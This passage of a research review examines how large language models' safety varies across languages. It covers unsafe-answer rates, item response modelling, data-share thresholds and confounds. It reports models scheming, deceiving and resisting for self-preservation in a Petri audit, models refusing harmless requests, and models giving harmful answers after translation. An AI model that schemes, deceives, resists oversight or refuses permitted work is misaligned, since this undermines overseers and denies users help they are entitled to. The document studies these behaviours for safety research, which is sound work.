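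Aziz and colleagues take the low refusal rate for harmless requests as a sign that the failure is specific to safety and that the models otherwise respond normally. Refusal rates alone can't establish that, because a model that rambled in reply to everything would also refuse few harmless requests. They also have evidence from the models' internal activations that the models often detect the harm in these languages and still fail to refuse.

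Selectivity also misses answers that are not refusals but are worse than they need to be. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure this loss. They took four large open models and compared each with a version whose refusals they had disabled. Both versions answered harmless requests that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer. The *Safety Cost* for a language is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins:

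cost in language L = P(the judge prefers the version without refusals, in L)

The *Marginal Safety Cost* is the cost in a given language minus the cost in English. It is positive if users of that language lose out more often than English speakers. The difference is more informative than the cost alone, because even two equally good models would each win some comparisons. Neither figure measures how much worse the losing answers are.

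The *Safety Gain* measures how much refusals help on harmful requests. It is the unsafe-answer rate of the version without refusals minus that of the normal model. In most cases, the non-English languages had a smaller gain than English and a higher cost, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. One might have expected a smaller gain to come with a lower cost, since a filter that rarely acts should do little good and little damage. Even Chinese, where the gain was nearly the same as in English, had a higher cost in most of the models. The difference from English was generally larger for languages with fewer resources.

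Outright refusals explain only part of the judge's preference for the altered model's answers, though they explain most of it on the set of requests closest to the line between harmless and harmful. On the other two sets, the normal model refused only slightly more often than the altered one, but the judge still preferred the altered one's answers more often in other languages than in English. When both models answered, the most common reason for the judge's preference was that one answer was more usable or covered more. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, one per language, each checked about 100 comparisons. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

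Qwen3-32B was the exception, with the largest downside in English. The altered version won 57.4% of the English comparisons and an average of 47.9% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The safety gain was mostly smaller in those other languages too, so the small downside there seems to reflect safety training that seldom took effect.

Disabling refusals might have changed more than safety, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the same pretrained base, Qwen3-8B. Both got 60,000 multilingual examples, then one got 20,000 English safety examples and the other got 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. The model without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and 41.6% in the other four languages. Here, too, safety training reduced performance most in English, the language of the safety data. A small drop in performance on harmless requests can therefore be a sign of weak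 safety, and needs to be read together with the unsafe-answer rate.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A language's unsafe-answer rate also depends on which models and requests a study used. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these influences with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a single table of right and wrong answers. Here, the students are models, the questions are harmful requests and a safe answer counts as right.

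The researchers used the 315 requests in ten languages from Deng and colleagues' larger test, and 16 models from five companies. They ran most of the models at four settings that control how randomly a model chooses words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 (directly usable help with the harm) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. They left out the 0.7% of answers that were missing, irrelevant or incoherent. Two people also scored a sample of 300 answers. One agreed with GPT-5.2 about whether an answer was safe in 93% of cases, and the other in 97%.

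The formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is about the model and the second about the request:

- θ (theta) is the model's general robustness.
- δ (delta) adjusts that for one language. It is negative if the model is less safe in the language than in English.
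- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes requests in general.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language, which the paper calls the cross-lingual safety gap.
- α (alpha) sets how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. With invented values of θ = 1.6, β = 0.2 and α = 1.5, the difference between the brackets is 1.4. The probability of a safe answer is then σ(1.5 × 1.4) = σ(2.1), or about 0.89, so the model gives an unsafe answer 11% of the time. In another language, where δ = −0.3, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.4, the first bracket is 1.3 and the second is 0.9. The probability of a safe answer falls to σ(1.5 × 0.4) = σ(0.6), or about 0.65, so the model gives an unsafe answer 35% of the time. If the request had no special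 problem in that language (τ = 0), the model would give an unsafe answer 23% of the time. About half of the increase over English therefore comes from a problem specific to this request and would not affect others.

The answers alone can't determine all of these values, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in the same language leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by picking 40 requests that behaved much the same in every language and holding their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are small. The split between the general difficulty of a language and the difficulty of individual requests depends partly on these choices.

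#### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the count by model, six of 16, is more informative. On a second set of requests, English was again the least safe for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed this result and eight GPT configurations now did. The result is therefore not limited to one set of requests or one company, although whether a given model shows it depends partly on the requests.

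Grok gave unsafe answers more often in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%), which had the lowest rate of the ten languages. Failure to understand the language explains little of this gap. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to look for Grok answers that showed such a failure, and it flagged 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and the English rate stayed at least six points above the other three.

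That result may not hold for languages with less data. Native speakers who labelled Grok-4's answers for TukaBench found deflections in 4% of the Swahili answers, 42% of the Igbo and 72% of the Amharic. The two checks also differ in strictness, because Zhang and colleagues counted any engagement with the content as understanding.

The reversal is a serious problem for the association claim. English very probably has one of the largest data shares in all of these models, yet more than a third of them are least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the mechanism. They suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety, which would not show up in data shares.

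#### Gaps in single requests

The prompt-specific gap τ was more often large in the languages with the fewest resources. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests outside the 40 reference ones were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. But language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. The rest depends on the individual request, so even a perfect count of the data for every language and subject might not predict it.

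Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, and its effect was concentrated in a few extreme cases. One translation, for example, turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which gives a model much less reason to refuse. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 to be poor or unintelligible. An AI model also judged 45 of the 315 English originals to be harmless or nearly so. Both findings also apply to the 2023 results, which used the same requests.

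The token count of a translated request, relative to the English original, had almost no correlation with τ. Tokenizer fertility could still predict safety, because γ would already include any effect on a whole language.

Models were also more likely to give both safe and unsafe answers to the same request when it was in a low-resource language. Researchers who test each request only once could easily mistake this variation for a difference in safety between two such languages.

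#### Predicting answers in a new language

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on answers they had not used to fit it. They report the *AUC*, the probability that the formula rates a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.940 when they left out a random fifth of the data and 0.875 when they left out a whole language.

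The second result is less useful for forecasting weak languages than it sounds. The formula has no answers from the new language with which to estimate δ, γ or τ, so it relies only on the robustness of each model and the hardness of each request. It does well because the models and requests that fail in nine languages mostly fail in the tenth too. An AUC within one language also hardly depends on how safe that language is overall, since making every answer less safe leaves the ranking almost unchanged. An AUC of 0.875 therefore doesn't show whether the new language will have an unsafe-answer rate of 5% or 25%. The formula also contains no information about training data.

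The simpler predictors in the same test show that language itself mattered little for these models. With a random fifth of the data left out, the average rate for each language gave an AUC of only 0.53. The average for each model gave 0.70, and a separate average for each model in each language gave only 0.71. The average for each request in each language gave 0.89. When the researchers instead left out all the models from one company, this last predictor beat the full formula, by 0.863 to 0.834, because the formula had no answers from which to estimate how robust those models were.

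## Whether languages with less data get less safe answers

The larger of the 2023 tests covered only ten languages, but in October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues published results for 60. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they took 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a language model to turn each one into templates, translate the templates and fill in the details in several ways. Eight open models each answered about 174,000 of the requests, and another AI model judged the answers. A smaller set of *localized* requests replaces a general detail with a real group, event or institution from the region where people speak the language.

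| Model | Original English (%) | English templates (%) | Translated (%) | Localized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
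| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English requests, but 13.7% of its answers were unsafe after translation. Llama-3.3-70B's unsafe-answer rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%, but translation explains only part of that fall because the English templates had already lowered the rate to 8.0%. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed near zero throughout, but GPT-OSS-20B also refused 31.8% of harmless requests made from the same templates, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B.

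From English to languages with less text, the rate rose in some models, fell in others and barely changed in two. Whether Gemma's rate rose or fell depended on the set of requests. On a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages, it rose from 0.8% to 3.2%.

Most models gave fewer harmful answers to localized requests than to translated ones, even though English safety data seldom mentions another region's extremist groups or slurs. Apertus-8B was the main exception. The reverse was also true in some individual languages. For example, Apertus-v1.5-8B's rate of harmful answers in Hausa rose from 11.1% on translated requests to 38.6% on localized ones. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested two models by changing only the local detail and keeping the rest of the wording fixed. The rates changed by two percentage points or less, but the models often failed on different requests. Of the requests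 that drew a harmful answer with either kind of detail, fewer than half did so with both. A language's share of the training data is the same in both cases, so it can't predict which of these requests will fail.

### Unsafe answers and published data shares

Of these models, only the Apertus and Olmo families have public training data. Neuwinger and colleagues do not compare their results with that data, but they give a rate for every language, so the comparison is possible. Apertus's training data includes FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages in languages other than English. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 13.3% of FineWeb-2's documents are in Russian, 12.7% in Chinese, 9.4% in German and 1.3% in Arabic, which ranks fifteenth.

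These figures are only a guide to the models' training data. The Apertus developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents in 20 large languages and a random sample in the others, so the final shares are different. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also lists FineWeb-2 among the newer model's sources. For Olmo, FineWeb-2 is only a proxy for how much text exists in each language.

| Model | 15 largest languages, unsafe answers (%) | 44 other languages, unsafe answers (%) | Rank correlation within the 15 |
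|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 9.2 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| Apertus-70B | 11.4 | 13.6 | −0.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.7 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 7.8 | about 15.5 | −0.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 22.9 | 21.4 | −0.8 |

The rank correlation would be −1 if the unsafe-answer rate rose with every drop in a language's share of the training data, and 0 if there were no relationship. With only 15 languages, values between −0.5 and 0.5 are common by chance.

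The Apertus models are safer in high-resource languages, but only by one or two percentage points on average, and individual languages often don't fit the pattern. Apertus-70B gives unsafe answers 24.0% of the time in Hungarian and 19.5% in Polish, both of which its developers class as high-resource, compared with 7.1% in Zulu.

Olmo fits the association claim much better, at least among the 15 largest languages. Olmo-3-7B has a rate of 8.5% in French, 16.0% in Russian, 31.1% in Turkish and 38.6% in Korean. But the trend does not continue into languages with very little text. The rate is 6.3% in Georgian, 5.4% in Armenian and 4.1% in Welsh, and Olmo is slightly safer on average in the 44 smaller languages than in the 15 larger ones. Mismatched generalization predicts this kind of rise and then fall in the rate as the amount of text shrinks.

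The larger Olmo model's results support that explanation. Its rate is much lower than the small model's in Korean (15.4%) but higher in Georgian (10.3%), Armenian (9.3%) and Welsh (13.3%), as expected if it understands the rarest languages better. However, the two models come from slightly different releases, so their safety training may also differ.

Excluding unusable answers can also change which languages have the highest rates. When Neuwinger and colleagues scored every answer, Apertus-8B's rate was 4.9% in Amharic and 9.6% in Yoruba, both below its average. In a later run, they scored only usable answers, and the rates were 31.8% and 26.7%, the model's two highest. The rates for most other languages changed by less than two percentage points.

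### New safety data, same pretraining

Neuwinger and colleagues then tested the effect of more safety training. They fine-tuned several models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, mixed with a larger amount of general instruction data, and then used preference training on each model's own answers. The new safety examples used only requests from outside HarmBench.

After this training, the average unsafe-answer rate fell from 10.3% to 1.4% in Apertus-8B, from 21.5% to 2.9% in Olmo-3-7B and from 15.9% to 2.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. A version of Apertus-8B that had only been pretrained reached 1.5% after the same training. The training didn't change any language's share of the pretraining data, so that share cannot by itself determine how safe a model's answers in that language will be.

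The improvement had drawbacks. Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%, and all three models did worse on a test of school mathematics. Apertus-8B's score fell from 63.3% to 51.4%.

Sixteen of the test languages were missing from the new safety data. In Apertus-8B, 14 of them ended up with rates between 0.8% and 2.1%, about the same as the languages in the data, but Hausa and Zulu stayed weak, at 6.9% and 9.7%. Amharic and Yoruba, which were in the safety data, fell to 1.3% and 1.2%. Scarce pretraining text may therefore matter most when a language is also missing from the safety data, but two languages in one model are limited evidence for that.

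### Accuracy as a predictor

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) found a stronger correlation. They gave the same 200 HarmBench requests to six models in ten languages. For eight of the languages, they also had each model's accuracy on a translated multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the unsafe-answer rate was −0.70, so models generally gave unsafe answers more often in the languages where they did worse on the exam.

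Atil and colleagues don't explain how they combined the six models. If they put every model and language into one list, differences between models could account for part of the result, since the two commercial models were both safer and mostly more accurate than the open ones. Calculating the correlation separately for each model avoids that problem:

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with unsafe answers | English (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) |
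|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.98 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.97 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.83 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.74 | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.72 | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.31 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The relationship holds within five of the six models. It hardly matters in practice for GPT-4o, where all ten languages have rates between 3% and 8%, but the differences in the open models are large enough to affect users.

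But accuracy is only a stand-in for data share, and none of the companies behind these six models publishes how much of its training data is in each language. Safety can also differ a lot within a resource band. Turkish and Arabic are both in the medium band, but Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 46.5% of the Turkish requests and 19.0% of the Arabic ones. The result is still good evidence that models tend to be less safe in languages they are worse at, and a developer can use this tendency to choose which languages to test first.

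### Scheming in six languages

Safety includes not scheming as well as refusing harmful requests. A model schemes when it secretly pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for scheming with Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model plays out a scenario with the tested model over several turns, and a second AI model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for various kinds of bad behaviour.

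Truong and colleagues averaged five of these scores, including deception, emotional manipulation and self-preservation. Chinese and English had the lowest averages, 2.06 and 2.08. Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese were all close to 2.64, and Vietnamese was highest at 3.16. Together, these four languages averaged 34.2% higher than Chinese and English.

The title implies more than the data can support. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has not published how much of the training data is in each language, so the researchers inferred from reports on related Qwen models that most of it is in Chinese and English. They could not rank the other four languages and treated them as one group. They therefore measured a difference between two groups of languages, which can't show how scheming changes with the amount of data. They call all four languages in the second group "low-resource", but Deng and colleagues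 classed two of them, Spanish and Vietnamese, as high-resource.

Self-preservation accounts for about half of the gap, which shrinks from 34% to 18% without that category. On self-preservation, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese scored between 2.6 and 4.4, while Arabic scored 1.0, the same as Chinese and English. All of these scores are multiples of 0.2, allowing for rounding, which suggests that each average may come from as few as five scenarios.

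The reported p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the grouping made no difference, is 0.019. That would normally be fairly strong evidence, but it is weaker here because of how it was calculated. Truong and colleagues randomly shuffled the 30 scores (six languages times five behaviours) between the two groups, as if the scores were independent. The five scores for Vietnamese, however, share the same translations, auditor and quirks of the judge. The hypothesis is about languages, and there are only six of them in the test.

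With languages as the units, there are only 15 ways to choose two out of six. Chinese and English have the two lowest averages, so this result is the most extreme of the 15. Its one-sided p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067, which is the lowest this design could produce. The study is a reason to test more languages, preferably in a model with published language shares, but it is weak evidence that scheming depends on pretraining data.

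### What else differs between the languages

Languages with little training data also differ from other languages in several ways that could themselves affect safety. Each of these differences is a confound, because it could produce the same pattern as a lack of data.

Poor ability in a language can hide a lack of safety. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. When asked for harmful instructions, the models gave unsafe answers 27% of the time in English and 12% in Yoruba, but they also refused much less often in Yoruba (12% against 52%). The paper concludes that poor comprehension was the main limit on the Yoruba answers. Differences in ability may also explain why Atil and colleagues found a far higher unsafe-answer rate in Swahili for Qwen2.5-14B than for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, although the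 larger model was safer in Bengali.

Refusal rates have the opposite problem, since confused answers lower them. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The paper links this order to how much text each language has, but that amount is an estimate. The paper also used only 14 requests per language, so one answer changes a rate by about seven points.

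*Tokenization* affects both sides of the comparison. Splitting words into many pieces is associated with lower accuracy, and it also inflates a language's share of the tokens. Languages can rank differently when counted by documents or words instead. Japanese is the fifth-largest language by documents in the Apertus list, but third by word count in *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the collection. None of the studies in this section measured how much tokenization contributes to unsafe answers.

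Being closely related to a large language can make up for a small share of the training data. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so similar that their speakers understand one another, though counts of web pages list them separately. Their unsafe-answer rates in MSafeTemp are nearly the same: 13.3%, 14.4% and 14.2% in Olmo-3.1-32B, and 2.5%, 2.2% and 2.6% in Llama-3.3-70B. Galician, a small language close to Portuguese and Spanish, has a rate of 4.8% in Olmo-3.1-32B, while Basque, which is also spoken in Spain but has no known relatives, has a rate of 18.2%. Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, had the same unsafe-answer and refusal rates as English on requests for harmful instructions.

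*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that, after the same safety training, models behaved alike in Polish and Czech, and in Portuguese and Spanish. Latvian and Lithuanian, the languages with the least data in the study, tended to have the highest unsafe-answer rates when the safety training was in another language. They are related to each other but have no close relative with much data, so it is hard to tell whether their higher rates come from having little data or from lacking such a relative. Being related to a language with more data doesn't always help. Apertus-8B's unsafe-answer rate is 7.8% in Spanish but 12.2% in Galician and 17.0% in Catalan.

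Safety training differs between developers, which is probably the most important confound. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in the same 12 South Asian languages with the same 6,000 prompts. Qwen gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time and GPT-4o 20.7%. The languages in the safety data also matter. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training on high-resource languages alone consistently did worse than training that also included other languages. Languages with less text also tend to have fewer safety examples, as they did in 2023.

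Llama-3.3-70B shows that a developer's choices can outweigh the amount of text in a language. In the MSafeTemp results, it refused at least 12% of harmless requests in ten languages, including Dutch, Estonian, Spanish, Galician and Vietnamese, and its unsafe-answer rate was 2.5% or lower in each. In 12 other languages, including English, Chinese, Japanese, Yoruba and Zulu, it refused fewer than 3% of harmless requests, and its unsafe-answer rate was always at least 5%. Both groups include languages with a lot of text and languages with very little. They differ in how readily the model refuses requests of any kind. Outsiders can't tell why this varies so much between languages, because Meta has not released the training data.

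After allowing for these confounds, many open models still seem to give safer answers in the languages with the most text than in those with a moderate amount. The trend may flatten or reverse in the rarest languages, and good multilingual safety training can remove most of it. None of these comparisons shows that the pretraining text is the cause. To predict how safe the answer to a translated request will be, it helps more to know the model than the language's share of the training text. Average rates after translation ran from 0.4% to 13.7% across the eight models in the main MSafeTemp comparison, while the gap between larger and smaller languages in the models with public data was at most about eight points and usually one or two.

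## Thresholds: gradual decline or sudden drop

Average safety scores for large and small languages don't show whether safety declines gradually as a language's share of the training data shrinks or drops suddenly below a certain share. This matters for forecasting because a gradual decline would already be visible in languages with plenty of data, while a sudden drop would be visible only in languages below the threshold.

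### Telling a threshold from a steep curve

A *threshold* is a data share at which a continuous measure of the behaviour, plotted against the logarithm of the share, jumps or abruptly changes slope, for example from flat above the share to steep below it. A curve without jumps whose slope changes only gradually has no threshold, however steep it is. For refusals, a suitable measure is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model refuses. The log-odds are zero when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and they have no upper or lower limit.

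An experiment can test only a limited number of shares, so it cannot prove that a curve has a true break. Researchers can instead test whether a curve with a break predicts results better than a smooth curve does at shares not used to fit either one.

Refusal rates alone can be misleading here. Suppose a model's refusal margin, measured in log-odds, falls by 3 with every tenfold cut in a language's share:

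| Data share | Refusal margin (log-odds) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6 | 99.8% |
| 1% | +3 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01% | −3 | 5% |
| 0.001% | −6 | 0.2% |

The margin falls by the same amount at every step, but a chart of the last column shows a sudden drop, with refusals nearly vanishing between 1% and 0.01%. The drop looks sudden because a percentage can't go above 100 or below 0, so it changes fastest in the middle as the margin falls. A developer who knew the margins at 10% and 1% could have extended the line and predicted the 50% refusal rate at 0.1%. If there had been a real threshold at 0.1%, those two measurements would not have helped predict it.

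### Jumps that come from the scoring

Researchers have debated the same problem with "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the model gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 11% of its answers are correct. At 90% per token, 35% are correct, and at 95%, 60% are, so steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a sudden jump in the share of correct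 answers.

A similar effect occurs in safety tests. Neuwinger and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token. Under that rule, if the probability of starting a reply with a refusal falls from 51% to 49%, the model can go from always refusing a request to never refusing it. Averaging over many requests smooths out this change, but the result for any single request will look abrupt.

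Giving partial credit doesn't always solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong. Berti and colleagues object that this measure treats 2724 as nearly right for the sum of 4237 and 5487, although it is 7,000 too low. Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams improved suddenly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. If the same were true within a language, there would be a critical share of training data, but it would differ with model size and length of training, since both affect the loss.

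Models trained on the same mix of data can also score differently by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it on mixes of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating each mix 80 times with different random values. With 5% questions, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% (the level of guessing) or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The two clusters also appeared when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy.

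Each of these models either learned the format or didn't, but the chance of learning it rose with the share of questions. A team that trained only one model per mix, as most developers do at full size, could have put the threshold at 6% or at 18%, depending on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness over the course of training, using ten random starts for each of five small model sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns the task needs, which determine the earlier words it draws on.

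### A threshold for memorising facts

The clearest evidence for a threshold in data share comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer in varied sentences. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models from scratch. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checking whether it completed the fact exactly.

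Models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mix. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds:

| Biographies' share of the mix | Facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.4 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so the models learned almost nothing at shares up to 0.25. From 0.3 they improved steadily. A smooth curve like the one in the refusal example fits these numbers badly. The log-odds hardly move below 0.25, rise by about 2.3 between 0.25 and 0.3, and rise by only 0.7 between 0.4 and 0.45. The loss on biographies, a continuous measure, also changes abruptly.

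The jump was larger in models with 410 million parameters, which trained on 1.28 million biographies. Recall stayed near zero up to a share of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. Gu and colleagues tested these models only at steps of 0.1, so the change could be anywhere between those two shares. They were also unable to repeat every experiment with other seeds, which matters given Zhao and colleagues' results. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in short runs with fewer biographies.

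At a share of 0.2, recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Above 0.4, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the total number of biographies seen mattered. Below 0.4, the training needed rose much faster as the share fell. At 0.25, the model needed more than twice as many steps as even exponential growth would imply.

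The share of the mix isn't the whole explanation. With the share fixed at 0.2, the researchers gave the 410-million-parameter model only some of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each one came up more often. Recall was 23.5% with 320,000 biographies, 37.5% with 640,000 and 39.8% with 720,000, but only 1.2% with 800,000. (These scores seem to be out of the full 1.28 million, so the run with 320,000 could score at most 25%.) Going from 720,000 to 800,000 made each biography only 10% rarer, but the model went from learning most of them to learning almost none. Since the share didn't change, the threshold is in how often each fact appears.

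### Why a limited model might ignore rare facts

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the limited amount of information a model can store. Their argument treats training as a budgeting problem.

Let M be the model's capacity in bits and r the biographies' share of the mix. The model tries to minimise its average loss:

average loss = r × (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

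Each bit the model stores about a biography lowers its loss on biographies by p, which is how often a given fact comes up in them. If biographies make up a fraction r of the training data, each bit lowers the average loss by r × p, and this reduction stays the same until the model has stored every fact.

Web text is different because it has a few very common patterns and a huge number of rare ones. If the model spends m bits on web text, its loss there is roughly C + A / m^α, where C, A and α are constants. The next bit therefore saves

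(1 − r) × αA / m^(α+1)

This is large at first and shrinks as m grows. The best strategy is to use each bit of capacity on whichever source currently offers the larger saving. The model therefore stores web text first, until another bit of it saves no more than a bit of biography would. If the model runs out of capacity before that point, it stores no biographies, however long it trains and even if they would all fit.

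The critical share is the one at which the two savings are equal just as the capacity runs out, that is, when m = M:

r × p = (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so

critical share ≈ αA / (p × M^(α+1))

The critical share falls as a power of model size because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Spending its remaining capacity on web text would reduce loss only slightly, so storing even a rare fact helps more. The critical share also depends on p, the frequency of each fact within the collection. If a collection has twice as many facts, each appears half as often, and the critical share doubles.

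To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues gave biographies different frequencies within a single mix and recorded, for each model size, the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. Their estimate of α from the loss on web text, 0.283, predicts an exponent of 1.283, but they measured 1.152. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare, rather than the predicted 19. Biographies made up only 1% of the mix in this test, so frequency has an effect even when biographies are a small share of the data.

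The main runs fit the theory less well. Between the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models, the critical frequency per biography fell only three- or fourfold, whereas the measured exponent implies a nearly eightfold drop. The theory also predicts a sharper change in recall than the table shows. At two bits per parameter, a figure Gu and colleagues cite from earlier work, 320,000 biographies would fill about a tenth of the small model's capacity. Recall should then go from zero to complete as the share rises by about three percentage points, but it was still at 58% about 20 points above the point where recall began to rise. One likely reason is that the theory describes a perfectly trained model, while the real runs stopped at 32 billion tokens.

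Gu and colleagues found a similar power law in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears. They define the threshold as the popularity above which a model answers at least 60% of questions correctly. Accuracy would also cross 60% in a gradual decline, so this result supports the effect of model size but provides little evidence about whether accuracy drops suddenly.

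### From biographies to refusals

These experiments can't be used to estimate a critical share for Thai or Swahili. The main thresholds were between 25% and 40% of the mix, while most languages make up well under 1%. Larger models have lower thresholds, and if the measured power law held up to 70 billion parameters, the critical share for the 1.28 million biographies would be around 0.1%. That figure depends on the size of the collection, and would be about 1% with ten times as many biographies.

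Text in a language is also far more varied than a set of biographies. Some words and facts appear very often and others almost never, so a model would cross thousands of thresholds as the language's share of the training data grew, and its average ability could rise quite smoothly. Gu and colleagues expect the same effect in mixed material such as Wikipedia. Their theory also assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, whereas texts in different languages share a great deal. A model that has learned in English that poisoning people is harmful may not need to store that fact again in Thai.

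Refusing is also more a general habit than a collection of facts, and models learn most of it after pretraining, in a second stage with its own data that the budgeting argument doesn't cover. Two of Gu and colleagues' other tests are a little closer to refusal because they involve a general procedure. The researchers mixed examples of calculating a slope, or of finding the largest of 30 numbers, into a collection of mathematical text, and found thresholds for both. The number task has far too many possible inputs for a model to memorise, so thresholds are not limited to stored facts. Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice format is perhaps closer still, since it is a way of responding.

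Thresholds for single facts could affect safety directly in specialised domains and slang. If a model has never learned that a word is a street name for a drug, it can't use that word to recognise a request as harmful. It probably can't help much with the request either.

That illustrates a difficulty with any threshold in pretraining data. If a model's understanding of a language collapses once the language drops below some share of the data, the unsafe-answer rate will suddenly fall, but it will suddenly rise if the habit of refusing collapses. Both could happen in the same model at different shares.

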